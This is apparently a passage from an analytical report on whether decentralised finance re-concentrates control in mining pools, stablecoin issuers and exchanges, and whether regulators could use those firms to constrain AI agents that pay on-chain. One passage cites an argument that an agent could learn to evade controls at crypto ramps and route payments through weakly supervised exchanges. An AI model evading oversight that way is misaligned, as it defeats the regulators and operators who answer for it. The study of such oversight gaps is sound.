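# Does decentralised finance re-centralise, and can regulators use that to constrain AI agents?

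## Background: on-chain finance, AI agents and the argument to be tested

In decentralised finance (DeFi), programs on a blockchain provide trading, lending and payment services in place of a bank or broker. A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and payments. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a full copy and add entries only through a shared procedure for agreeing on the next batch, or block. Bitcoin showed from 2009 that strangers could keep a payment ledger this way without a bank. In 2015, Ethereum added the ability to run programs on the ledger. Activity is "on-chain" if the ledger itself records and executes it, which excludes trades that an exchange records only in its own books.

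On-chain finance was designed to remove intermediaries. Yet a few firms now dominate block production, the issuing of dollar-backed tokens and the exchange of crypto for bank money, and governments can give orders to firms. Developers have also begun to give crypto to AI-driven software. Whether the dominant firms could constrain that software depends first on what such a firm does in an ordinary payment.

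### One transfer, from signature to block

*Transactions*, a page of the documentation on ethereum.org, uses the example of Bob sending Alice 1 ETH, or one unit of ether, Ethereum's own coin. Bob's account has a pair of keys. The private key is a long random code that he uses to authorise payments. The public key, which other people may see, lets them check that authorisation and determines the address to which they send him money. Bob needed nobody's permission to create the keys, and neither contains his name.

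Bob's wallet, the program that stores his keys, writes a short message with Alice's address, the amount, the maximum fee Bob will pay and a running number that stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice. It signs the message with his private key and sends it to a node. The node checks the signature and checks that Bob's account can cover the amount plus the maximum fee. If so, it adds the message to a pool of pending transactions and passes it on to other nodes. *The lifecycle of a transaction*, by the training firm Cyfrin, likens this pool to a waiting room.

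Every 12 seconds, Ethereum's software selects one validator, a participant that has locked up coins for the right to propose and approve blocks. That validator proposes the next block, usually one that a specialist block builder has assembled, and Bob's payment goes through once a block includes it. Other validators then vote on the block until it becomes final, after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it. On Bitcoin, miners do the equivalent job, using computing power to compete for the right to propose a block.

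The fee pays for computation, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units. In the documentation's example each unit costs 190 gwei (billionths of an ether) as a base fee, plus a tip of 10 gwei:

(190 + 10) × 21,000 = 4,200,000 gwei = 0.0042 ETH

Bob's balance therefore falls by 1.0042 ETH and Alice's rises by 1 ETH. The network destroys the base fee of 0.00399 ETH, and the validator keeps the remaining 0.00021 ETH, which gives it a reason to include the payment.

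Alice could also have been a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain. A smart contract has its own address, and it holds and moves assets by fixed rules. To use one, Bob sends it a transaction whose data field names a function and supplies its inputs. The nodes run the code and record the result. If the gas runs out partway, they undo the contract's changes, but Bob still pays for the gas. A DeFi exchange or lender is a set of such contracts. Much of this activity has moved to layer-2 networks, which are built on top of a main blockchain and are cheaper to use. One of them, Base, belongs to the US crypto exchange Coinbase and carries many of the payments that AI agents make.

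### Keys, custodians and dollars

A crypto wallet holds only keys, and the coins themselves are entries on the ledger. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, by staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains this and describes two ways to hold the keys. Owners who keep the private key themselves have sole control, but may lose the assets permanently if the key is lost or stolen. They can instead leave the key with a custodian, often an exchange, which provides a login and customer support, but they may then lose the assets if the custodian fails or is hacked.

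The difference matters more to a regulator than to the owner. A custodian can refuse to sign a transaction, and a court or agency can tell it to refuse. With self-custody, no firm stands between the owner and the network. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of links between AI agents and blockchains, describes a private key as a bearer asset because whoever has it controls the money, whereas the provider of an ordinary web service can limit or withdraw a customer's access.

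Ether and bitcoin fluctuate too much to be convenient for pricing goods. Stablecoins are tokens meant to solve this problem by holding a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and most issuers back theirs with reserves. The most important stablecoin for agents is USDC, issued by the US company Circle. USDC is a smart contract with a table of balances, so a payment in USDC is a call to a contract that Circle controls, and Circle has given itself the power to block addresses in that contract.

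Someone must also turn bank money into crypto, using a service called an on-ramp. An off-ramp turns crypto back into bank money. Both need bank accounts, and regulators commonly require them to identify their customers. Coinbase's wallet for AI agents combines several of these services. According to Base's *Wallet setup* guide, the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, and the companion page on the *CDP Agentic Wallet* lists a command that adds USDC through Coinbase's on-ramp. An agent needs Coinbase to spend from this wallet, even though it doesn't have to ask its owner.

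### Why developers give agents crypto

An on-chain AI agent is AI-driven software that can sign blockchain transactions without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or firm that deploys it and can be held to account for it. Algithami identifies five patterns for connecting agents to blockchains: reading data only, simulating or proposing transactions, executing under delegated authority, signing autonomously, and working in groups of agents. Software that only reads data, or that drafts transactions for a person to sign, falls outside the definition used here. Trading bots have signed transactions unattended for years, but they follow fixed rules. An agent built on a language model interprets instructions in ordinary words and chooses its own steps, which makes it more useful and harder to predict.

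Developers give two main reasons for equipping agents with crypto. One is identity. US rules require a bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows who each customer is, as the legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes, and software has no identity of the kind the rules require. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for a blockchain-based system for agents, adds that an agent cannot enter binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor it. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said in March 2026 that agents cannot pass a bank's checks but can have a crypto wallet, according to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026). Coinbase had started selling wallets for agents a month earlier.

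The reason is weaker than it sounds, because although an agent cannot open an account, its operator can open one and let the agent spend from it. Card companies already offer products that allow this. But Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) recorded that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. A crypto wallet lets the agent pay but does not supply that framework.

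The other reason is cost. Agents buy things such as a single database query or a few seconds of computing, and they buy them often. Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025), in *x402*, the white paper for Coinbase's agent payment protocol, put the usual card fee at 30 cents plus 2.9 per cent, against less than a hundredth of a cent in network fees on Base. For scale, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million payments through that protocol on Base in 280 days, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. A card fee on 32 cents would be 31 cents. (Ling and colleagues classed 85 per cent of those payments as fictitious or internal to a linked cluster of wallets, so the count is poor evidence of demand.)

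Coinbase's figure is probably the most favourable one available. *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025), the company's launch post of the same day, put on-chain fees at 1 cent, a hundred times as much. Circle tells developers that payments below a cent are uneconomic on-chain unless someone bundles many of them into one settlement. Even at 1 cent, crypto is much cheaper than charging a card for every purchase. Its advantage is much smaller over an account that the operator tops up once a month, which is how most software firms already buy such services. The protocol also no longer ties agents to crypto. Coinbase has handed it to a foundation whose 40 members include Visa and Mastercard, and the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts that foundation, says the protocol supports cards as well as stablecoins.

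### An agent that gave its money away

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 worth of coins on Solana, another large blockchain, and told it to become a millionaire. Strangers created a token named after the agent and assigned 5 per cent of the supply to its wallet. The agent began buying small amounts of the token and sending them to people who asked for help. When a user of the social network X asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives the fullest account.

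Pash traced the error to a crash. When the agent restarted, it had its saved files but had lost the conversation that recorded the 52 million tokens it already owned. It bought a few more, read its balance, treated the whole balance as the new purchase and gave it away.

Estimates of the agent's loss vary. SolanaFloor valued the tokens at $441,000 and Pash at about $450,000, while the crypto news site ForkLog gave $250,000. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000, which is the best guide to what a quick sale could raise. The network had no ground for rejecting the payment, because the signature was valid and the balance was sufficient, and nobody could recall it afterwards. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses the case to show that a crude limit, such as a cap on amounts or a list of permitted recipients, can stop such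 a payment without any inquiry into what the agent was trying to do. However, somebody has to be able to impose that limit.

### The argument in four premises

If some firm is in that position for most agents, a regulator could work through the firm. The case for thinking so has four premises:

1. On-chain finance reliably re-centralises: control returns to a few parties in a system designed to spread it among many.
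2. The dominant parties can refuse transactions, and regulators can order them to.
3. AI agents that transact on-chain depend on those parties.
4. The resulting leverage lasts, even when firms or agents relocate and when the political climate changes.

Leverage here means a regulator's power to change what an agent can do by giving orders to a gatekeeper, not the use of borrowed money. A gatekeeper is a party whose cooperation a transaction needs or whose refusal can delay it.

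*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025) comes closest to making this argument in print. Peter Denton works in payments operations at the Bank of England and wrote the piece for a blog where Bank staff give their own views. Denton argues that in conventional finance a few banks and card networks can see and block most payments, and already do so under money-laundering and sanctions law. An agent cut off from them could not act on a meaningful scale, so withdrawing access would work as a "kill switch". Crypto is the obvious way around this, and Denton has two replies. Most hiring and purchasing still runs through regulated finance, so an agent paid in crypto must eventually use a ramp between the two systems. Decentralised networks also probably develop their own chokepoints, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. Denton asks only for enough centralisation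 to make undesired behaviour costly, not for perfect enforcement.

That covers the first three premises, in varying depth. Denton relies on general research on complex systems to argue for re-centralisation and offers no measurements of blockchains. Denton barely mentions the fourth premise, and qualifies the claim about ramps with "at least at present".

Marino and Juels (2025) give the fullest statement of the opposing view in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. They hold that the controls banks apply are not viable on a blockchain "by design", because generally nobody can freeze an account, halt a transaction or delete a contract. They allow exceptions for ramps, custodial wallets and stablecoin issuers, which is much the same list as Denton's. But they argue that an agent that learns to avoid controls at the ramps can transact without impediment,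 and that it can use weakly supervised exchanges and issuers to do so. The two sides therefore roughly agree on where the gatekeepers are but disagree about how hard it is for an agent to go around them, which neither side quantifies.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The first fails if today's dominant firms lose their position to many small ones. The second can fail however large the firms are. If validators that propose a third of Ethereum's blocks refused Bob's payment and the rest accepted it, the refusals would delay it by six seconds on average. The third fails for an agent that keeps its own key, earns ether and buys only from sellers who take ether. The fourth fails if the firms move abroad or the rules change under pressure. FinTech Weekly reports that in January 2026 Armstrong withdrew Coinbase's support for a US Senate bill on crypto markets hours before a committee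 was due to work on it, and that the committee postponed the session. This sequence does not prove that the withdrawal caused the postponement, but the fourth premise depends on rules withstanding this kind of pressure.

The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. A reader who gives the first premise an 80 per cent chance, and each later one 80 per cent if those before it hold, should give the whole argument about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The argument may also hold for some agents and not others. For example, the third premise holds completely for an agent whose keys are held by Coinbase, but may not hold at all for one that holds its own keys and never uses a dollar token.

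## What re-centralisation means and how it is measured

The first premise is that control over on-chain finance will return to a few parties. This is hard to test because "decentralised" has at least three meanings. It can mean that a system runs on many machines, that many people or firms own those machines, or that nobody can decide an outcome alone.

### Machines, owners and decisions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, drew a similar distinction in a 2017 essay, which the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *what does decentralization really mean*. He calls the number of computers "architectural" decentralisation and the number of people or organisations controlling them "political" decentralisation. A third type, "logical" decentralisation, concerns whether a system keeps one shared record, which every blockchain does by design. He discusses whether the owners act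 independently in a separate section on collusion. Bitcoin had many miners in 2017, but Buterin doubted that they chose independently when those with 90 per cent of the computing power could turn up at the same conference.

A large share does not always bring power, either. Buterin gives the example of an online community that uses one forum for convenience, on the understanding that everyone will leave if its owner misbehaves, so the owner can decide very little.

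Writers confuse these meanings outside blockchain research too. In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) found that computer science has no universally accepted definition of the term, and that writers often equate distributing components with distributing control. In federated learning, for example, many devices train a shared AI model using data that stays on each device. Researchers widely call this decentralised, although in the standard design every device depends on one central server to combine the results.

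For a regulator, the ability to decide matters most. Buterin points out that a validator who stands to lose $50 million by cheating will still cheat if someone threatens to kill them, but that if ten people share the stake, the attacker must threaten all ten at once. A lawful order is a milder form of pressure, but the number of parties who must receive it before it has an effect matters in the same way.

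A system can re-centralise even as its machines and owners grow in number, if a few parties regain the power to decide. Researchers can rarely observe that power directly, so they measure concentration, the share of an activity that the largest parties account for, and treat it as evidence of control.

### Three measures of concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) comes from competition policy. With shares s in per cent and n parties, it is the sum of the squares:

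HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. US antitrust agencies lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800 in 2023. Squaring market shares gives large firms most of the weight, which suits a measure of concentration, but the index does not account for the share needed for control. One firm with 51 per cent and thousands of tiny rivals scores about 2,600, while four equal firms, none with a majority, score 2,500.

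The Nakamoto coefficient addresses that gap. Srinivasan and Lee (2017), in *Quantifying Decentralization*, named it after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. With the shares in order from the largest down and a threshold T, it is:

N = the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > T

The threshold depends on the system and on what the parties might do together. More than half of Bitcoin's computing power is enough to rewrite recent history, while a third of the coins staked on Ethereum is enough to stop blocks from becoming final. Both thresholds are for actions other than blocking a payment. As with Bob's payment, validators that leave a payment out of their own blocks only delay it. To block it, a majority would also have to reject other validators' blocks that contain it. A low Nakamoto coefficient therefore shows that few parties could dominate a network if they cooperated, but not that a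 regulator could make them block an agent.

The coefficient also leaves out everyone outside the leading group, and it has no clear meaning where no threshold exists. For example, a stablecoin issuer can freeze its own coins without anyone's help but cannot freeze a rival's, whether it has 30 or 60 per cent of the market. In *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, a reply to Srinivasan and Lee, Harding adds that miners with less than half of the computing power can still reverse a payment if they are willing to spend money on the attempt.

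The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income and wealth, averages the gaps between all pairs of parties. With x for each party's holding and x̄ for the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, for perfect equality, to nearly 1. It is the least useful of the three measures here because it measures inequality without accounting for how few parties there are. A monopolist scores 0, and so do a hundred equal firms. The result also depends heavily on whether researchers count parties with nothing. Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers measure blockchain decentralisation, give the example of holdings of 3, 2 and 1, which have a Gini of 0.22. Adding a party with nothing raises it to 0.42.

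The main studies of change over time use a fourth measure, Shannon entropy, which is −Σ p log₂ p for shares p written as fractions. It is measured in bits, and higher values mean less concentration. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2ᴴ equal parties, so 3 bits correspond to eight. Entropy responds to every change in the distribution, but it can be high even when one party dominates, if there are many small ones. If one party has 51 per cent and a thousand others split the rest equally, the entropy is 5.9 bits, the same as for 59 equal parties.

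### Who counts as one party

Suppose six operators produce a network's blocks, with shares of 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10 per cent. The HHI is 900 + 400 + 225 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 1,950. The two largest have exactly half, so it takes three operators to form a majority. If the operators with 20, 15 and 10 per cent turn out to belong to one owner, the shares become 45, 30, 15 and 10.

| Measure | Six separate operators | Three with one owner |
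|---|---|---|
| HHI | 1,950 | 3,250 |
| Nakamoto coefficient, above 50% | 3 | 2 |
| Nakamoto coefficient, above one third | 2 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Shannon entropy | 2.47 bits | 1.78 bits |

Nothing on the ledger has changed. On a network where a third of the stake is enough to stop blocks from becoming final, the owner could already do so, but the first column does not show this.

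Undetected common ownership can make a system look less concentrated on the HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient, but never more. Counting two parties as one raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares, and either lowers the Nakamoto coefficient or leaves it unchanged. The Gini coefficient can move either way. If the six operators turned out to belong to two owners with 50 per cent each, the Gini coefficient would fall to 0 while the HHI rose to 5,000.

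Of the 20 studies that Ovezik and colleagues reviewed, 14 did not try to group addresses or blocks by owner. When the reviewers grouped bitcoin holdings this way, using public information about which addresses belong to exchanges and other known organisations, the HHI was higher in every period from about 2016 than it was without grouping. Grouping can also overstate concentration, because an exchange's wallet may hold the coins of millions of customers. Whether to count that wallet as one holder or as millions depends on the research question.

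In *From Concept to Measurement*, Aliyu, Kannengießer and Sunyaev (2025) list the units that could be counted: a single validating computer, a mining pool, a staking provider, an operator, an organisation or the ultimate owner. The choice, they say, depends on the purpose of the analysis. For a regulator, the natural unit is whoever can receive an order and carry it out. The exchange therefore counts as one party, because it can refuse to move its customers' coins. Mining pools are a less clear case, because their members can leave.

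Other measurement choices matter as much. Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, measured who held UNI, the token of the exchange Uniswap, and how it moved between addresses from March to June 2026. They varied which holders to include, which types of address to exclude, the period over which to add up transfers, and whether to group addresses by owner. Across versions that they all consider defensible, the HHI of holdings ranged from 109 to 2,336, while the Gini coefficient varied by less than 0.003. By the 2023 standard, an HHI of 109 indicates no concentration problem and 2,336 indicates a highly concentrated market. Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a range together with the choices behind it. This seems right, but few of the figures in circulation are reported that way.

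They also found that the conclusion can reverse depending on which activity is measured. Over the same 90 days, ownership of UNI was about as unequal as ownership can be, with a Gini of 0.99 or more, but the flow of UNI between addresses had low concentration, with an HHI of only about 400.

Harding raises the more basic problem that much of the raw data is voluntary. Miners sign their blocks by choice, exchanges report their own trading volumes, and anybody can create new addresses for free. Harding hopes that privacy will improve until nobody can take such measurements. Large operators would also have a reason to look like many small ones if regulators used concentration to decide whom to give orders to.

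### Why control might return to a few

Economies of scale are the most familiar reason. *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021), by Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), argues that a validator's running costs are mostly fixed. If machines and staff cost $10,000 a year, they consume 20 per cent of a $50,000 income but 0.2 per cent of a $5 million income. The larger validator can reinvest more or charge its customers less. This effect is weaker when fixed costs are small, as they can be on Ethereum, where an ordinary computer is enough to run a validator.

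Small participants also want a steady income. Bitcoin adds about 52,600 blocks a year, so a miner with one hundred-thousandth of the computing power wins a block about once every two years on average and has a 59 per cent chance of winning nothing in a given year. Joining a pool that shares its winnings replaces these rare, large rewards with small, regular payments. The miner's average income stays about the same, minus the pool's fee, but the pool's operator becomes a much larger participant than any member.

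Network effects draw users to the same services, because people want the stablecoin that others accept and the exchange where others trade. The BIS economists attribute the growth of Tether, the first stablecoin, partly to its early users, who attracted more. They also note that many blockchains gave insiders a large part of the initial coins, so control of those blockchains was concentrated from the start.

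Anonymity also pushes networks towards centralisation. A network that anybody may join cannot distinguish one person with a hundred accounts from a hundred people, so it cannot give each person one vote. It has to give influence to those who commit the most computing power or coins. Theorists have concluded that full decentralisation is impossible without a system for verifying identity. But this result rules out only perfect equality, and a network can fall far short of that and still have hundreds of independent parties.

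The BIS economists' main argument is that some centralisation is inevitable and full decentralisation is an illusion. Economists have long held that firms exist partly because no contract can cover every eventuality, so somebody must have authority to decide the cases it leaves out. The BIS economists apply the same reasoning to code and call the problem "algorithm incompleteness". No programmer can specify what a lending program should do in every future crisis, so every DeFi platform has some way of making decisions, usually votes by holders of a special token, who are often the platform's developers.

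The argument is good, but it supports less than the first premise needs. It shows that someone must handle unforeseen cases, but not whether that is three founders or ten thousand voters. Developers can also publish a contract that nobody can alter and let users bear the consequences of its gaps. And the power to change a program's fees or add a product is different from the power to refuse a particular payment. The argument does suggest where regulators could look for people to hold responsible, which is how the BIS economists use it.

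Other forces work against re-centralisation. High profits attract competitors, anybody can copy open-source code, and users can move their coins in minutes. Theory alone does not establish which forces are stronger, so the word "reliably" in the first premise needs support from data.

### What happened over fifteen years

Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025) made the broadest attempt to find out whether crypto is re-centralising, in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* They calculated the entropy of five activities across seven blockchains, including Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, over each blockchain's lifetime, which is more than 15 years for Bitcoin. The activities include marketplaces for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique digital items such as artworks.

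| Activity | What the shares measure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Block production | Blocks | Less concentrated on most chains, but more so on Bitcoin since late 2021 |
| Software development | Changes to the code | Less concentrated at first, then more so from 2020 (Bitcoin) or 2022 (others) |
| Exchanges that hold customers' coins | Trading volume | No lasting trend |
| DeFi programs | Value of deposits | Less concentrated from 2018, then level from late 2021 |
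| NFT marketplaces | Trading volume | Near-monopoly before 2022, then a sharp fall in concentration and a partial return |

Ju, Valavi and colleagues conclude that crypto has largely become more decentralised over time, which seriously weakens the claim that re-centralisation is inevitable. In the table, only software development, NFT marketplaces and Bitcoin's block production fit the predicted pattern of decentralising and then re-centralising.

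Several facts weaken the headline finding, though. A new blockchain starts with a handful of participants, so some early fall in concentration is almost automatic. Two of the seven chains, BNB and Ronin, let only approved validators take part, and their entropy rose in steps as those in charge admitted more validators but kept the power to choose them. The study also counts each address that receives block rewards as a separate party, so its figures for block production are a best case for decentralisation, as the researchers acknowledge.

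The result for exchanges matters most to the wider argument, because exchanges are a main route between crypto and bank money. Their entropy stayed between 2.24 and 3.48 bits even as new exchanges kept entering, which is the entropy of a market with between five and eleven equal exchanges. The market was never spread out, so strictly it did not re-centralise, but a market that stays in the hands of ten firms is just as useful to a regulator as one that does.

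NFT marketplaces show how quickly a dominant firm can lose its position. OpenSea had most of the trade before 2022, and average entropy was 0.29 bits, close to the zero of a monopoly. A rival, Blur, launched a test version in May 2022, and entropy later peaked at 2.35 bits. Ju, Valavi and colleagues suggest that the near-monopoly had lasted because unique items are hard to compare across sites, whereas users of interchangeable tokens can easily compare prices and switch. On that reasoning, dollar stablecoins and token exchanges should be more open to challenge than NFT marketplaces were, unless network effects keep their users from switching.

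Long-run trends do not show what causes concentration, so Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied three sudden events in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, first released in 2025.

China banned crypto mining in May 2021. At the time Bitcoin miners used chips that can do nothing else, while Ethereum miners used general-purpose graphics processors. The researchers compared the change in Bitcoin's entropy with the change in Ethereum's over the same months, so that influences common to both would cancel out. Relative to Ethereum, Bitcoin lost 0.21 bits from a starting level of 3.69, roughly a drop from 13 equal miners to 11, and took more than six months to recover. The number of Bitcoin miners went up by about five over the same period while the HHI also rose, so a simple count would have given the wrong answer. (Ovezik and colleagues likewise found that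 on chains that rely on mining, the number of participants is a poor guide to concentration.)

In November 2022 the German hosting company Hetzner shut down the Solana validators on its servers, which represented about a fifth of all staked coins. Compared with a weighted mix of four other chains, Solana lost 0.38 bits of entropy from a starting level of 8.79, and about 326 validators went offline. The researchers estimate that entropy recovered in about 49 days. They attribute the speed to validators being able to move coins to another server in hours, whereas miners have to ship machines. That is plausible, but China's ban displaced about three quarters of Bitcoin's computing power, and the larger shock could explain much of the difference in recovery time.

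The third event was Ethereum's switch from mining to staking in September 2022, known as the Merge. Entropy rose from 3.9 to about 5.2 bits, and nearly 700 more participants produced blocks. Ju, Kumar and colleagues write that concentration among the largest validators did not change, but their regression table shows the Nakamoto coefficient rising from about 3 to 4.3 and the HHI falling from about 1,220 to 870, both statistically significant changes. The largest validators' share of blocks apparently fell somewhat, although four or five addresses still produced more than half of them. The estimates were made without a comparison chain, so they may include the effects of other changes at the time.

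In both forced disruptions, concentration rose and later fell. If the pull towards a few parties were as strong as the first premise implies, the survivors would probably have kept at least some of their gains.

Lending programs are a more recent example of falling concentration. *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (2025) tracked how several of them spread their deposits across blockchains. The HHI fell to about 6,000 for Aave, one of the largest, and to just above 4,000 for Silo, a smaller one. But these figures measure where each program's deposits are, and the same people may still run a program that operates on six chains.

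### What would refute the first premise

The first premise is false if it means that every part of on-chain finance drifts back to a few parties. Block production on Ethereum and Solana became less concentrated. The concentration of DeFi deposits also fell, then levelled off.

The argument about AI agents needs only the narrower claim that, at any given time, a few owners control at least one service that agents' payments depend on, and that neither new competitors nor shocks change this for long. A payment passes through several services, so one concentrated service is enough if users cannot easily avoid it.

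The evidence against that claim would have to cover every such service, with shares grouped by ultimate owner. A reasonable test is that, for several years and through at least one serious shock, the HHI stays below 1,000, the score of ten equal firms, and no group of fewer than about ten owners can block a payment, though the exact numbers are a matter of judgement. More validators would not be enough to meet the test, nor would one dominant firm replacing another, since a regulator could send its orders to the new firm. Dispersed ownership is most likely to appear first in block production. Just before the Hetzner shutdown, it took about 55 addresses to produce a majority of Solana's blocks, although nobody has shown that they had 55 separate owners.

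## Who produces blocks: mining and staking

If ownership is dispersing anywhere in on-chain finance, the change should appear first in block production. Since 2022, Bitcoin mining has become more concentrated, while the share of staked ether held by its largest holders has fallen.

### Why the pool chooses the transactions

Nearly all Bitcoin miners join pools because sharing rewards gives them a steadier income. AntPool and most of the smaller pools now use a scheme called full pay-per-share, in which the pool pays miners for every unit of work whether or not it finds a block.

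This moves the risk to the pool's operator. A pool with 1 per cent of the computing power finds about ten blocks a week on average, but luck typically moves the total about three above or below that. The operator owes miners the same amount however many blocks the pool finds, so a small pool needs large reserves or a backer.

The operator also builds the block. Its node picks from the waiting payments, arranges them in a draft called a template, and sends each machine a job derived from the template. The machine tries trillions of variations a second until one qualifies as a valid block. The job represents the payments only as short codes computed from them, so the machine's owner cannot see from it which payments the pool left out. Under the usual protocol, an owner who objects to the pool's choices can only change pools.

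### Pool shares in 2026

Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* covers the 1,008 blocks (about a week's worth) up to early October 2026. The last column marks pools that researchers suspect of using AntPool's block templates.

| Pool | Share of blocks | Suspected AntPool group |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry USA | 26.6% | |
| AntPool | 21.0% | Yes |
| F2Pool | 16.4% | |
| ViaBTC | 9.8% | |
| SpiderPool | 7.0% | |
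| SecPool | 4.2% | Yes |
| MARA Pool | 3.8% | |
| Luxor | 3.5% | Yes |
| OCEAN | 2.9% | |
| BTC.com, Braiins and Binance Pool | 3.1% | Yes |
| Others | 1.8% | |

Foundry belongs to the US firm Digital Currency Group and is based in Rochester, New York, according to Fortune's *Foundry*. AntPool belongs to Bitmain, the Chinese company that dominates mining machine manufacturing.

One week is a small sample, so a pool with 27 per cent of the computing power can, by luck, mine anywhere from about 24 to 29 per cent of the blocks. But luck probably doesn't explain all of the movement during 2026. In mid-May Hashrate Index put Foundry at 31.6 per cent, AntPool at 15.3 and F2Pool at 11.4.

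The longer history comes from 0xB10C, a pseudonymous researcher who monitors the pools. In May 2017, when concentration was at its lowest since pools became dominant, the two largest pools had less than 30 per cent of the computing power and the six largest had less than 65 per cent. These shares were around 35 and 75 per cent from 2019 to 2022, and above 55 and about 90 per cent by December 2023. 0xB10C's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) found that six pools were mining more than 95 per cent of blocks, counting AntPool and its suspected partners as one. Counting pools by the names on their blocks, the October 2026 figures are 48 and 85 per cent, so mining is somewhat less concentrated than at the peak but still well above the level of 2019 to 2022.

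A pool can do some damage with less than half of the computing power. 0xB10C notes that a pool with 40 per cent has about an even chance of out-competing all the others over six blocks, the customary wait before a recipient treats a large payment as settled. In March 2026 Foundry mined seven blocks in a row and displaced two that AntPool and ViaBTC had already published. *Two block reorg at height 941880* (0xB10C, 2026) documents the event from the logs of monitoring nodes. Few of those nodes received Foundry's first two competing blocks in full until its third was ready. One participant in the discussion took this as a sign that Foundry had held them back deliberately, while others suspected a network fault. The streak alone does not show that Foundry withheld blocks, because a pool with 30 per cent of the computing power should have a run of seven every six or seven weeks.

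Size also brings a little extra profit. A pool that finds a block can start on the next one immediately, while its rivals must wait for the block to reach them. *The Rich Get Richer in Bitcoin Mining Induced by Blockchain Forks* (2025) proves that, if these delays are constant, a miner's profit rate rises linearly with its share of the computing power. The advantage is probably tiny today, and it explains pooling much less well than the need for a steady income does. In the discussion of the Foundry case, Anthony Towns, a Bitcoin developer, uses a figure of one visible race between competing blocks per thousand blocks. At that rate, a pool that never lost a race would earn only about 0.1 per cent more than average.

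### Pools that work from AntPool's templates

Pools usually sign their blocks, and most statistics rely on those signatures. But a small pool can take its jobs from a larger one, put its own name on them and pass them to its miners. The finished block then carries the small pool's name, even though the larger pool chose the transactions. 0xB10C calls this proxy pooling.

The jobs reveal how similar two pools' blocks are. Each job contains a list of codes called Merkle branches. The first covers one transaction, and each later one covers up to twice as many as the one before, so the last covers about half the block. Two branches match only if they cover the same transactions in the same order. 0xB10C's *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024) counts a match on the last branch as half of the similarity score, a match on the one before as a quarter, and so on. Two pools that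 match on only the first seven of ten branches score about 12 per cent.

0xB10C collected 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations between June and September 2024. Two pools that probably ran unmodified software independently of each other scored 1 per cent, because small differences in which payments had reached them soon made their jobs diverge. AntPool and Poolin scored 99 per cent, and AntPool and BTC.com scored 98. Braiins scored 32 per cent with AntPool, which is far above chance but too low to suggest a plain copy. Nine pools with some link of this kind mined 37.6 per cent of blocks in the final month. 0xB10C wrote at the time that it was not proven that a single entity was behind all nine.

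Shared mistakes strengthened the case that some mining pools are run together. Four times between December 2024 and March 2025, AntPool, Poolin and Binance Pool sent out jobs for blocks that awarded the miner more new bitcoin than the rules allow. Every node would have rejected these blocks. On the first occasion, the limit was 3.125 bitcoin and all three pools claimed exactly 3.28460944. Braiins and Ultimus made similar errors on three of the four occasions. In *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (2025), 0xB10C concludes that one entity operates these pools.

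In 2026, however, the group did not always act together. In July, F2Pool mined two rival blocks. Poolin, Ultimus, Binance Pool and CloverPool (the new name of BTC.com) all switched from one to the other after about seven seconds, but AntPool did not, according to *F2Pool mines two blocks at height 956337* (2026). The group split again in August, and 0xB10C (2026), in *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, suspected that Poolin gets its templates from a different node, probably connected to AntPool's. Separate nodes could still be under common management, but they make it less certain that an order to Bitmain would change every template in the group.

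Small pools plausibly use Bitmain's templates as a form of insurance. No BS Bitcoin's *AntPool & Bitmain Acting as 'a Pool of Pools'* reports 0xB10C's early findings, along with speculation that Bitmain guarantees the small pools' payouts if they use its templates. If so, small pools depend on a large one for steady payouts, just as small miners depend on pools.

*AntPool & Friends*, from mainnet.observer, lists eleven pools in the suspected group. Those that appear in the October figures have a combined 31.8 per cent, more than Foundry. If they are counted as one party, a majority takes two parties instead of three, the six largest have 95 per cent instead of 85, and the HHI rises from about 1,620 to 2,150, above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The evidence is weaker for SecPool and Luxor than for the others. Without those two, the group has 24.1 per cent, and it and Foundry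 still have a majority by less than one percentage point.

### Would miners leave a pool that refused payments?

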